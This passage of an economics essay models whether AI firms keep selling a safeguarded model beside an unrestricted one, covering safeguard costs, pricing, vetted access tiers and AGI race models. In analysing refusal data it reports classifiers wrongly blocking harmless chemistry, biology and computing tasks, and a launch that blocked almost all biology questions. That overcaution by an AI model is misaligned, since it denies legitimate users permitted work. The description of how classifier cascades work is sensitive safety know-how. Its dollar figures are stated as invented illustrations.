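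The firm now charges $100 for either version. Supplying the safe version to ordinary users costs the firm *c* per user and no longer protects a higher price elsewhere, so it does this only if *w* exceeds *c*. This is the same threshold as for two firms in a price war, even though the firm still makes $100 per user from unrestricted AGI.

If the free model replaces only part of what the limits remove, the firm can still charge part of the premium. Suppose the free model is worth $25 of the $40 to a capability-seeking user. The firm can then charge $15 extra, and the threshold is $3.75. The lag of four to seven months that the UK's AI Security Institute measured on cybersecurity tests would let a firm charge a premium for whatever its newest model can do that the free ones can't yet.

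The free model also lowers the social threshold, because *h* counts only damage that would not have happened anyway. If $20 of the $30 in damage comes from misuse that the free model would allow anyway, *h* is $10, and society wants the safe version only up to a unit cost of $10. The remaining $10 might come from accidents that a free model on someone else's computer would not have caused. The firm ignores both the misuse and the accident damage.

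### A rival that sells the safe version at cost

Now suppose the competitor is a developer that wants as little unrestricted AGI in use as possible. It sells the safe version at cost, for *c*, while a profit-seeking firm sells the unrestricted version. (The firm could sell a safe version as well, but it would earn nothing from it at that price.)

The firm can charge *d* more than its rival and keep only the capability-seeking users, which earns λ(*c* + *d*) per user in the market. Or it can charge slightly less than *c* and take everyone, which earns *c*. Taking everyone pays better if

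$$c > \frac{\lambda d}{1-\lambda},$$

which is $10 again. The threshold is the same as for a single firm because the choice is the same. By selling everyone the unrestricted version, the firm gains *c* on each ordinary user and gives up *d* on each capability-seeking one.

When *c* is $20, the firm would earn $12 per user in the market by charging $60 to a fifth of users, and $20 by undercutting, so it undercuts and the rival sells nothing. To keep the ordinary users, the rival has to cut its price to $10, where the firm earns $10 from either strategy. The rival then loses $10 on each ordinary user, or $8 per user in the market. That comes to $80 million with 10 million users and $8 billion with a billion.

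If *h* is $30, each $8 of losses prevents $24 of harm, which a rich donor might consider a good bargain. But the losses grow with the number of customers and continue as long as the product is on sale.

The rival does better if ordinary users want safety for themselves. With *w* at $15, the firm has to price $15 below the rival to win them, and because it can't tell its customers apart, it gives capability-seeking users the same discount. Undercutting is then profitable only if *c* is above (*w* + λ*d*)/(1 − λ), which is $28.75 here.

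| Who sells AGI | Highest unit cost at which ordinary users get the safe version, if *w* = $0 | The same, if *w* = $15 |
|---|---|---|
| One profit-seeking firm | $10 | $25 |
| Two identical profit-seeking firms | $0 | $15 |
| One profit-seeking firm, beside a free model that replaces the whole premium | $0 | $15 |
| One profit-seeking firm, against a rival selling the safe version at cost | $10 | $28.75 |

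So when the cost is between $25 and $28.75, a socially minded rival keeps a safe version on the market that a single profit-seeking firm would have withdrawn. This narrow range disappears if *w* is zero.

### Why Gans's developer does not try to win

Gans's idealised developer has much the same aim as this rival, but it must also break even, because its funders want the safe product to pay for its own development. It does not control the technology, since others can develop AGI too, at considerable cost.

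Suppose a for-profit firm and a socially minded developer both already have AGI, and the developer sells only the safe version. Because it faces a competitor, the for-profit firm releases only the unrestricted version. If the developer charges a high price, nothing changes. If it charges a competitive price, the for-profit firm cuts its own price and more people buy unrestricted AGI, which works against the developer's purpose.

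In the two-group model a price cut cannot have this effect, because everyone already buys at $100. The effect appears once some people are priced out. Suppose five light users, who would pay only $30 for either version, join the eight ordinary users and two capability-seeking ones, and *c* is $8. A profit-seeking firm on its own sells the safe version at $100 and the unrestricted one at $140, and earns $1,016. The two capability-seeking users buy unrestricted AGI and the five light users buy nothing. Now a rival offers the safe version for $8. The firm would earn $96 by selling the unrestricted version only to the two capability-seeking users at $48 each, and almost $120 by selling it to all fifteen people for slightly less than $8. It therefore sells to everyone, and unrestricted use rises from two people to fifteen.

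The result depends on the cost. If *c* were $5, the firm would earn more from its two keenest customers, and the rival would supply safe AGI to the other thirteen. Gans's general claim that the developer can do "literally nothing" to help holds for only part of this small market.

If the socially minded developer develops AGI first, a for-profit firm must decide whether to develop its own. Gans allows that the revenue might not cover the investment, in which case the developer would keep the market and nobody would have unrestricted AGI. But he thinks it more likely that the for-profit firm would enter. If the firm would enter anyway, the developer gains nothing by its own standard from arriving first, so it has no reason to push hard. The developer would probably lose the race in any case, since a for-profit firm has more to gain from winning.

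Gans's explanation changed between the two versions of his paper, but his conclusion is equally firm in both. According to the abstract of the 2023 working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, the developer has "neither the incentive nor ability" to minimise unrestricted use once it competes with for-profit firms, and it "cannot preempt" them. In the 2025 abstract, Gans writes that the developer can minimise unrestricted use, but only "at a prohibitive financial cost", and so "does not preempt".

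A large enough endowment would overcome the obstacle if it is the cost, but more money won't help a developer that lacks the ability. The two-group model fits the later wording better, because the rival can hold unrestricted use at 20% when *c* is $20 for as long as somebody pays the $8 per user.

### What winning is worth

The break-even constraint limits what the developer can spend on the race, because it must recover that spending by selling the safe version. A sole seller of the safe version earns *v* − *c* per user. A sole profit-seeking seller earns $108 − 0.8*c* if it keeps both versions and $100 if it drops the safe one, and picks whichever is higher.

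| Unit cost of safety, *c* | Worth of winning to a profit-seeking firm, per user | Worth of winning to a developer that sells only the safe version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $108 | $100 | $8 |
| $5 | $104 | $95 | $9 |
| $10 | $100 | $90 | $10 |
| $20 | $100 | $80 | $20 |
| $50 | $100 | $50 | $50 |

Gans's ranking holds even when safety is free, but the difference is then small enough that better researchers or a modest donation could make up for it. With 10 million users, the difference is $80 million on a prize of about $1 billion. When safety has a unit cost of $50, the safe developer can afford to spend only half as much as its competitor. The profit-seeking firm avoids most of this cost because it never pays for safety for more than four-fifths of its users, and it pays nothing once the unit cost exceeds $10.

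The last column is also what the profit-seeking firm would earn if it came second and entered against a rival selling the safe version at cost. Against that rival, it can charge only for what its own product adds, which is the premium or the saving on safety. Costly safety therefore also makes a second company more likely to enter, and the developer does best when none does. If developing AGI costs a second company $12 per user, it stays out when *c* is $5, because it would earn only $9 per user after entering, but enters when *c* is $20, because it would earn $20. Gans assumes that safety is cheap, which gives his developer its best chance of keeping the market to itself.

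### What a socially minded firm should charge

If such a developer did win and stay alone, it would still have to choose its prices. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, study a monopolist that cares about social welfare as well as profit and sells an AI that can replace human workers. They begin with Lerner's rule for a firm that cares only about profit:

$$\frac{P - MC}{P} = \frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

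where *P* is the price, *MC* is the unit cost, and ε measures how sharply sales fall when the price rises. For a socially minded firm, they replace the 1 on the right with a number *M*. Wanting more people to have access to AI makes *M* smaller. Worrying about workers whose wages the AI pushes down usually makes it larger.

They then work through 525 American occupations, imagining in each case an AI that does the job at half the cost of a worker. The profit-maximising firm begins with a markup of about 32% over its unit cost. A firm willing to give up a dollar of profit for two dollars of benefit to the economy charges about 15%. A firm that balances profit only against disruption to the labour market starts above 32%, and its caution wears off as workers move to other jobs. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that an AI firm with market power should mostly refrain from using it. (Restrepo is on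 the Economic Advisory Council of Anthropic, one of the companies their advice would apply to.)

Their analysis covers only AI that is well aligned or narrow, and it leaves out existential risk. When a product harms outsiders, its price must include that harm to reflect its true cost. In the two-group model, with *c* at $20 and *h* at $30, a sole seller pricing this way would charge $20 for the safe version and $30 for the unrestricted one. Ordinary users would buy the safe version and capability-seeking users the unrestricted one, which is the best outcome for society at those values. If *h* were $80, the unrestricted version would cost $80, and capability-seeking users would also choose the safe one.

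These prices don't help a developer that must fund a race. At $20 and $30, it would earn only $6 per user above its own unit costs, while a profit-seeking winner would earn $100. The developer must also be the only seller, since any competitor could sell the unrestricted version for less than $20 and take every customer. Lehr and Restrepo find that competition changes their advice too. With several AI firms, prices are already close to cost, so cutting them further would gain little, and the remaining social reasons mostly favor charging more.

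### Whether more competitors mean more danger

In the two-group model, competition from a second identical firm eliminates the premium, so a third does no further damage. Economists who study the race to develop AGI, before any firm has a product to sell, disagree about whether each additional competitor makes things worse.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, splitting the same total resources among more firms moves spending from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. But in an earlier model, Polborn (2025), one of the three authors, found that the danger arises only once there are two competitors, and that adding more makes all of them less reckless. His opening example is the race between the American and German atomic bomb projects in 1942. A second competitor adds danger in both models, but the effect of further competitors depends on the model.

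Tsoy is more optimistic about competition among the businesses that use an AI system, because they generally invest more in safety than they would if they jointly maximised the industry's profit. When three businesses sell close substitutes, a small cut in one business's accident costs per unit benefits that business about 2.6 times as much as it benefits the industry, because over half of the business's gain comes from sales taken from the other two.

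This compares competitors with a cartel, and it does not mean that adding competitors increases safety. As the market gets more crowded, each business's target for safety data falls because it has fewer sales to spread the expense over. If doubling the data halves the remaining accident costs, going from two close competitors to ten lowers the target by 38%. In large markets, the AI provider can make up for this because its safety work serves all the businesses and it can charge each of them.

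The two results are compatible because the models differ in who is harmed and in what the firm gives up for safety. The businesses in Tsoy's model bear the cost of accidents and pay for safety in advance, so in the two-group model *w* is positive and *c* is zero. The condition *w* > *c* therefore holds, and competition preserves safety. In the race that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe, spending on safety makes a firm less likely to win the prize, and the catastrophe would harm everyone.

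One company can easily be in both situations. It may work hard to stop its chatbot from giving customers bad legal advice, because a rival's chatbot makes fewer such mistakes, while cutting short the tests for dangers that no customer would notice. Evidence that competition has made AI products more reliable is therefore little help in judging how it affects the risk of catastrophe.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are also more hopeful than Gans about the influence of a single cautious developer. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, a firm that can convincingly commit to going slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. Its caution relieves the pressure on them to hurry. Gans's developer has the opposite effect on its competitor. By selling a safe product at cost, it puts pressure on the competitor's price, and the competitor responds by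 selling more of the unsafe product. A developer with a mission could first slow its rivals and then, once they all had products, drive them to sell unrestricted AGI more cheaply.

### When the developers would suffer too

The private threshold leaves out the harm per use because outsiders bear it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents a race in which a developer is no more careful when the catastrophe would destroy the developer as well.

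Two developers compete for a prize worth *V*. Deploying AGI costs *I*, and with probability π it goes well. If it goes badly, each of them suffers a loss of *D*, whoever deployed. When the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are

$$\text{leader: } \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad \text{follower: } -(1-\pi)D.$$

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same whether a developer leads or follows, so it does not affect that choice. A developer prefers to lead once *V* is above *I*/π, but it prefers deploying to nobody deploying only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where developers deploy even though they expect to end up worse off than if nobody did.

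Suppose *I* is 10, π is one half and *D* is 100. The region then runs from 20 to 120. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, the upper end rises to 220. A greater danger therefore widens the range of prizes for which the race makes no sense, but it doesn't make firms less willing to enter. Dziuda, one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, explains their similar finding in the same way, saying that firms expect to suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they may as well try to win.

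The weak point is the assumption that someone will deploy. Under that assumption, a follower gains nothing by waiting, because the leader deploys at once with the same chance of disaster. If waiting could lead the other side to wait too, *D* would matter again. The paper cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the loss from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first, but sets this result aside because their players choose before the race begins.

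Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that firms can hold back even after a race has begun. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady pace below the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. In one equilibrium, equally advanced firms both pause if they are only slightly past the safe point and race if they are far past it. *Strategic Preemption*'s claim that danger never deters firms is therefore too general. Another possible equilibrium is that both always race, and faster safety research does not eliminate it, even when the research advances almost as fast as the firms can. According to the summary of these results in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier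 AI* (2026), perpetual racing can be sustained when the risk is low but not when it is high, and firms find it harder to hold back when they can't see each other's capabilities.

The preemption model also contradicts Gans on whether a careful developer should try to win. If a developer believes that its own AGI would go well with probability π₁ and its rival's with a lower probability π₂, its gain from leading rises by

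$$D(\pi_1 - \pi_2),$$

which the paper calls the "saviour premium". Take *I* at 10 and *D* at 100 again, and suppose the developer puts its own chance of success at 55% and its rival's at 50%. The premium is 5, and the prize that would make it deploy falls from about 18 to about 9. The developers most afraid of a catastrophe can be in the greatest hurry. Each of them may also believe that it is the safer one, and they can't all be right.

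In the preemption model, the winner takes everything and a less careful rival never gets to deploy, which gives a developer a reason to hurry. Gans's developer lacks that reason because winning does not keep its competitor out. Which model is more accurate depends partly on *c*, the cost of supplying the safe product, because a late entrant gains more from competing with a safe product when *c* is higher.

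## What is known about the cost of safety and the demand for it

The $40 premium, the 20% share and the other numbers so far are invented. AI companies now sell versions of the same model with more and fewer limits, so we can compare some of these numbers with real figures. The figures are best for *c*, because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published measurements. They are much worse for λ, *d* and *w*, which depend on what customers would do with a choice that most of them don't have.

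### What safeguards cost to run

Anthropic screens users' requests and Claude's answers with classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that stop exchanges that look like help with, for example, making a biological weapon.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first published version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised computing costs by 23.7%. Claude also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests from Claude.ai users, though Anthropic could not distinguish this increase from chance. The subscription in the earlier example takes $20 of computing, so *c* would be $4.74, nearly half of the $10 threshold, for protection against one family of dangers.

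*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs much less computation. It applies a simple formula, called a probe, to the intermediate numbers a model produces while writing an answer. In an example based on one of Google's open models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe runs on all traffic, and a separate classifier checks only the exchanges that the probe flags.

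The team, all at Anthropic, ran this system for a month from 1 December 2025 on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. This was a shadow test, so the system's decisions did not affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic estimates that using the system with its larger Opus 4.0 model would add roughly 1% to computing. At that rate, *c* is 20 cents on $20 of computing.

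The paper compares four designs:

| Design | Computing cost of the safeguard, relative to the first generation | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier first, then a better one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe first, then a probe and a classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% |

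The 3.5% is a share of the old safeguard's cost, not of the cost of serving a request. The new safeguard therefore adds 3.5% of 23.7%, or about 0.8%, to the cost of serving a request, which agrees with Anthropic's estimate of 1%. Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the drop is only about a third in the paper's own comparison, where the first-generation design refused 0.073%. The last design used an eighth of the computing of the one before it but refused slightly more. A firm can evidently make its safeguards cheaper by accepting a few more wrongful refusals, which should be counted against the saving.

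These are the best measurements available for any symbol in the model, but the seller made them on its own product, and they cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The percentage also depends on which AI model the classifiers guard, because a separate classifier does about the same work for any model and so makes up a larger share of the total cost when the model is cheap to run.

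Anthropic's newer models have broader safeguards. In June 2026 the company launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer limits, for approved customers. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic's launch announcement does not give the running cost of these classifiers. Even if they used five times as much computing as the weapons classifiers, *c* would be only $1 on the same subscription.

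Handing requests to an older model may save the firm money. Fable 5 costs customers twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. If the computing costs differ in the same proportion and 5% of use goes to Opus, the firm saves 2.5% of its computing, more than the 1% that the weapons classifiers add. The true *c* for this kind of safeguard could therefore be slightly below zero, with the burden falling instead on users who get a worse answer.

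The cost of safety also depends on spare capacity. When a firm has more demand than its computing can serve, computing spent on safeguards displaces paid use, so *c* is the lost revenue rather than the electricity bill. If safeguards use 1% of the computing for a $100 subscription, *c* would then be $1 instead of 20 cents. Anthropic expected so much demand for Fable 5 that it planned to take the model out of its subscription plans after two weeks, until it had enough computing to put it back.

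### People and paperwork

Human review is far more expensive than a classifier, so a firm can afford it only when the classifiers flag few requests. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer paid $60 an hour spends five minutes on each flagged request. Each review then costs $5. If the classifiers flag 0.05% of requests, review costs an average of a quarter of a cent per request. A request with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs the customer 4.5 cents at Fable 5's launch prices, so review would add nearly 6% to the price. If the classifiers flagged 5% of requests, review would average 25 cents per request, more than five times what the customer paid.

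Some of this cost may move to the buyer. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September 2026 launch announcement for the next version, describes a system for large companies in which the data needed to detect misuse stay in cloud storage that the customer controls. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. This lowers *c* for Anthropic, but it also makes the safe version slightly more trouble for the customer, so part of the cost becomes a lower *w*. The social cost of staff time is the same whether Anthropic or the customer pays the wages.

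Checking customers has a different place in the model. A firm that vets the buyers of its unrestricted version spends that money on capability-seeking users, while *c* is the cost of serving everyone else. If vetting costs *g* per capability-seeking user and all of them pass, the firm keeps only *d* − *g* of each premium, and the private threshold becomes

$$\frac{\lambda(d-g)}{1-\lambda}.$$

With the original numbers, a $20 check halves the threshold from $10 to $5. Vetting reduces harm from the unrestricted version, but it also reduces the money available for safety in the restricted one. A firm could charge applicants for the check, but they would then pay less for the product. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules for such checks, which give some idea of the work involved but not of what it costs.

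### What wrongful blocking costs the user

An average refusal rate of 0.05% is negligible for most people, but some users meet refusals frequently. *Constitutional Classifiers* tested the 2025 system on two sets of harmless chemistry questions. The system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the questions from a general exam and 26% of those from a harder set that requires expert knowledge. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that some wrongful refusals result from saving on computing.

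Outside researchers found even larger differences between models. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three Claude models on 844 records of biological sequences, some harmless and some encoding toxins.

| Model | Refused to deal with toxins | Refused to deal with harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |

Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of harmless sequences and Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, a more than fivefold difference, yet Sonnet 5 was little more cautious about toxins (the ranges of uncertainty for the two toxin figures overlap). Safety therefore doesn't require a fixed loss to honest users, and a firm can reduce that loss by building better safeguards. The difference in refusals would matter a great deal to a geneticist, but someone planning a holiday would never notice it.

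When Fable 5's safeguards step in, users get a weaker answer more often than no answer. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes requests that the safeguards were right to divert, and the company did not say what share were harmless. It said that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and expected some users to find them frustrating. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. In the model's terms, Anthropic accepted a negative *w* in exchange for an earlier start.

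Anthropic has since recovered some of the loss. In its tests, an August update cut diversions of biology questions by about 85%, mostly on everyday matters such as lab results and symptoms. In September, the company told programmers who use its Claude Code tool to expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards. Professional biologists gained much less, because Anthropic still kept their research questions from Fable and offered them its Opus models instead.

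One test comes close to measuring the loss directly, because Fable and Mythos are the same model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult computing tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's footnote, which attributes the gap to tasks where its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The 66 tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, and none is about cybersecurity, so the safeguards intervened in error.

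Fable therefore lost about 8% of its score on work the safeguards were not meant to affect. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the true loss could be considerably smaller or larger. The safeguards Anthropic shipped are more precise than the ones tested, and the tasks are much harder than most people's, so 8% surely overstates what ordinary users lose. Engineers and scientists can still reasonably take it as a warning.

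Whether customers would pay to avoid this is a separate question. Fortune (2026) reported that some had complained about earlier filters blocking harmless requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives evidence closer to what customers do. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla's business does better when customers use several models, and his users may not have acted on what they wanted. Still, his account suggests that *w* can be negative enough to affect sales.

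### Whether anyone pays more for safety

The evidence for a positive *w* is the weakest of all. Fable's sales are not evidence for it, because most of its customers are not allowed to buy Mythos. A purchase shows only that the buyer thinks the safe version is worth its price. The buyer may value the safeguards, tolerate them, or not know about them.

Researchers can ask people in a survey how much extra they would pay for a safe AI, but respondents don't have to pay the amount they name. In Besley and Ghatak's British figures, ethical shopping fell from 83% in intention to 5% in practice. If a survey found that people would pay $15 extra for a safe AI, and that amount shrank in the same proportion, the real *w* would be 90 cents. There is no particular reason to expect the same drop for AI, but a survey alone can't distinguish a *w* of $15 from one of 90 cents, and the two lead to very different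 predictions.

A proper test would offer a random group of customers the same model with and without its safeguards, at various prices, and charge them real money. But this would give dangerous capabilities to anyone who chose the unrestricted version. Researchers could safely test limits on less dangerous capabilities, or run the experiment with customers who have already passed a check, but they would learn little from either about what the general public would pay to avoid contributing to a catastrophe.

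Large businesses have mostly asked for privacy. Anthropic at first required that it keep 30 days of data from all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to detect attacks spread over many requests. It then worked with more than 100 customers, in industries such as banking and healthcare, on the arrangement that lets them keep the data themselves. These customers will apparently accept monitoring for misuse if Anthropic doesn't hold their data, but that doesn't show that they would pay extra for it. Businesses have reason to pay for safeguards that protect their own files, as in Oi's account of risky products, but a safeguard against biological weapons doesn't benefit the company that buys it.

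The calculation at the end of this section sets the positive part of *w* to zero for lack of a better estimate. A firm that knew its customers could easily improve on this guess.

### Two versions of the same model

The Fable and Mythos releases are the closest real counterpart to the choice in the two-group model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, which reports the company's safety tests, describes one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards. Before June 2026 there was only a restricted form, Mythos Preview. It was priced at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to Quartz (2026).

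| Release | General version, price per million tokens (input / output) | Restricted version, price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | none | $25 / $125 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | $8 / $40 | $8 / $40 |

Anthropic has charged the same price for both versions since it first had two to sell, but it limits who may buy each one. At first, only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In October, Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals, all of which include Mythos 5.1 (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

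The Korean summary *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026) describes the conditions of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Individual researchers can apply for the lowest level, which covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. Only organisations can apply for the next level, which allows them to stage attacks on systems to find weak points. Anthropic blocks less at each higher level but carries out more checks. Members must let Anthropic retain their data. Those on the lowest level also have until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, the passwords that let one program call another.

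These conditions are a burden on users, although they are not a fee. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance in return for models without the filters. If an organisation spends 40 hours of staff time at $100 an hour on its application and new logins, access to Mythos has cost it $4,000 before it uses the model.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes a similar system with three levels. Anyone can use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Approved defenders get the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group, responsible for critical infrastructure, gets a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to be more permissive and does not expect to be much more capable. Like Anthropic, OpenAI requires stronger account security from people with the most permissive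 access.

GPT-5.5-Cyber would be an almost ideal product for measuring *d*, since it differs from the ordinary model mainly in which requests it will carry out, but the announcement gives no price.

### How many want the limits removed, and what they would pay

The only sizeable price difference between a restricted model and a general one is between Mythos Preview and Fable 5. Mythos Preview cost two and a half times as much, which would be a $150 premium on a $100 subscription. But the two were sold at different times, and buyers of Mythos Preview were paying for the most capable model then available as well as for the absence of limits. They also had no safe version to compare it with. The $150 is therefore better treated as a high guess at *d* than as a measurement.

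The premium is zero at the later prices, but that doesn't measure *d* either, because a price shows only what the firm decided to charge. Customers who apply, accept surveillance and change their logins to get Mythos must value it over Fable by at least enough to justify that trouble. They might be willing to pay much more for it, but Anthropic has not tested this by charging a premium.

Some evidence on λ comes from the number of organisations that Anthropic admitted as trusted partners. According to eWeek, this had grown to about 200, in more than 15 countries, by early June 2026. The figure is only a weak guide to how many wanted access, and it leaves out everyone with bad intentions, who would be among the keenest customers if the firm sold to anybody.

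The share of sessions in which Fable's safeguards are triggered may be a better clue, since in those sessions a user wanted something the limits took away. Fewer than 5% of sessions involve a diversion, but the share of users affected could be much larger. At a 5% rate, if diversions fell at random and each user had 20 sessions, 64% of users would meet at least one. If the same users met them in every session, the share would be 5%. The true share is probably closer to 5%, because some users, such as security analysts, trigger the safeguards repeatedly in their work. Many users who meet a diversion also wouldn't pay anything to avoid the next one.

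For λ, 5% therefore seems a generous estimate, at least among legitimate customers of today's models, and the 20% in the running example looks too high. A firm selling to specialists could have a much larger λ. Anthropic's August update also shows that λ depends partly on the firm's own choices. When safeguards stop blocking questions about lab results, some people who would have paid to escape the limits no longer have a reason to.

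### Price discrimination, caution or government pressure

In the two-group model, anyone can buy either version, and the firm uses price to keep ordinary users from buying the unrestricted one. Anthropic and OpenAI instead vet customers and turn away some who would pay, which the firm in the model has no reason to do.

Anthropic's prices don't fit price discrimination well. In the economic model, adding a safe version lets the firm raise the price of the unrestricted version from $100 to $140. When Anthropic added Fable in June, the price of the model it sells only to approved customers fell by 60%. The cost of running that model may also have fallen. But Anthropic could easily have charged a premium, because approved customers were already paying $25 and $125 for their existing model, and Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable or somewhat stronger.

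Anthropic charges extra for speed and capability and gives some groups a discount, but it charges nothing extra for lifting the safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that is up to two and a half times quicker, at double the standard price. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and verified scientists can get a steep discount on a team plan. This pricing is what one would expect if speed separates customers better than safety limits do.

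Both companies also give away some of the benefits of their restricted systems. Anthropic (2026) offers open-source software projects free security scans by its strongest models, and OpenAI offers selected open-source maintainers usage credits and conditional access to a security tool. The free scans make it hard to argue that Anthropic restricts Mythos in order to sell access at a high price, but they don't prove selfless motives, because they may win goodwill and future customers.

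Caution explains Anthropic's safeguards better than the premium does. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions in Fable 5, knowing that this would annoy legitimate users, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. A firm interested only in the premium would have had no reason to set such broad limits, since they made the safe version less valuable to buyers. But caution and profit are hard to separate here, because a disaster traced to Claude would be terrible for business. The broad safeguards also let Anthropic start selling its best model to the public weeks or months earlier, and the safeguard against copying protects Anthropic from competitors at least as much as it protects anyone else.

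The US government also had a part in this. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 "in collaboration with the US government" and planned to widen access in consultation with it. Later in June, the company suspended both models. *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported that Anthropic restored selected organisations' access to Mythos once the government agreed. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to US organisations, and Anthropic developed its access programme for biologists with the government.

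Government pressure explains who got access, and when, better than it explains why there are two versions. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April and OpenAI announced its three levels in May, both before the June suspension. Officials may have pressured both companies earlier and less publicly. OpenAI's announcement mentions conversations with national security leaders, but outsiders can't easily tell whether these were friendly or were warnings.

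The companies' behaviour also differs from the model's prediction about competition, which is that two identical firms in a price war would both sell the unrestricted version to everybody unless ordinary users would pay more than *c* for safety. Anthropic and OpenAI compete hard and their customers complain about safeguards, but both kept the safeguards on their general models throughout 2026. Most likely, both have ruled out selling the unrestricted version to the public, whether from caution, fear of the government or worry about their reputations.

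### Putting the figures into the threshold

Suppose a user would pay $100 for AI without limits and uses $20 of computing. If safeguards add 1% to the computing, *c* is 20 cents. If they also divert 5% of the user's work to an older model, and that work is worth half as much when the older model does it, in line with its price, the user loses $2.50 of value and *w* is −$2.50. The safeguards then cost $2.70 per ordinary user, more than nine-tenths of it in lost value.

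The premiums have to cover that $2.70. The table shows the premium revenue available per ordinary user, λ*d*/(1 − λ). The calculation assumes that the firm would otherwise sell the unrestricted version to everyone, that both groups lose the same $2.50 on the safe version, and that the firm either vets users at no cost or does not vet them. The three values of *d* are the premium Anthropic charges now, the one in the running example, and the one implied by the old price of Mythos Preview.

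| Share of capability-seeking users, λ | *d* = $0 | *d* = $40 | *d* = $150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0 | $0.04 | $0.15 |
| 1% | $0 | $0.40 | $1.52 |
| 5% | $0 | $2.11 | $7.89 |

Only the bottom right-hand figure is above $2.70. To keep the safe version, the firm needs a premium of at least $51 if λ is 5% and at least $267 if λ is 1%. The computing alone would be much easier to pay for, since four of the nine figures are above 20 cents.

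More precise safeguards, with 60% fewer diversions, would reduce the user's loss from $2.50 to $1 if lost value falls in proportion. The total would then fall to $1.20, which three of the nine combinations cover. Making the classifiers free to run would save only 20 cents. For a user whose work resembles the Terminal-Bench tasks, however, the loss could be around $8, which none of the combinations would cover.

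On these figures, a firm free to sell unrestricted AI to everyone would probably not sell a safe version to earn the premium. At Anthropic's current prices, *d* is zero and the threshold is −$2.50, so the firm would drop the safe version even if the safeguards cost nothing to run. Anthropic nevertheless sells Fable to the general public and limits Mythos to a small group.

A firm that has ruled out selling the unrestricted version to the public would lose all its ordinary users if it dropped the safe version, as in the earlier example where half of all users would pay a $150 premium. Each ordinary user pays $97.50 for the safe version and uses $20 of computing, so the firm keeps selling it until *c* reaches $77.50. Even the 2025 classifiers, at $4.74, were far below that. If the firm or its competitors again considered selling the unrestricted version to the public, the threshold would fall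 to at most $5.39, using the highest values of λ and *d* in the table.

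## Taxes, liability, subsidies and bans

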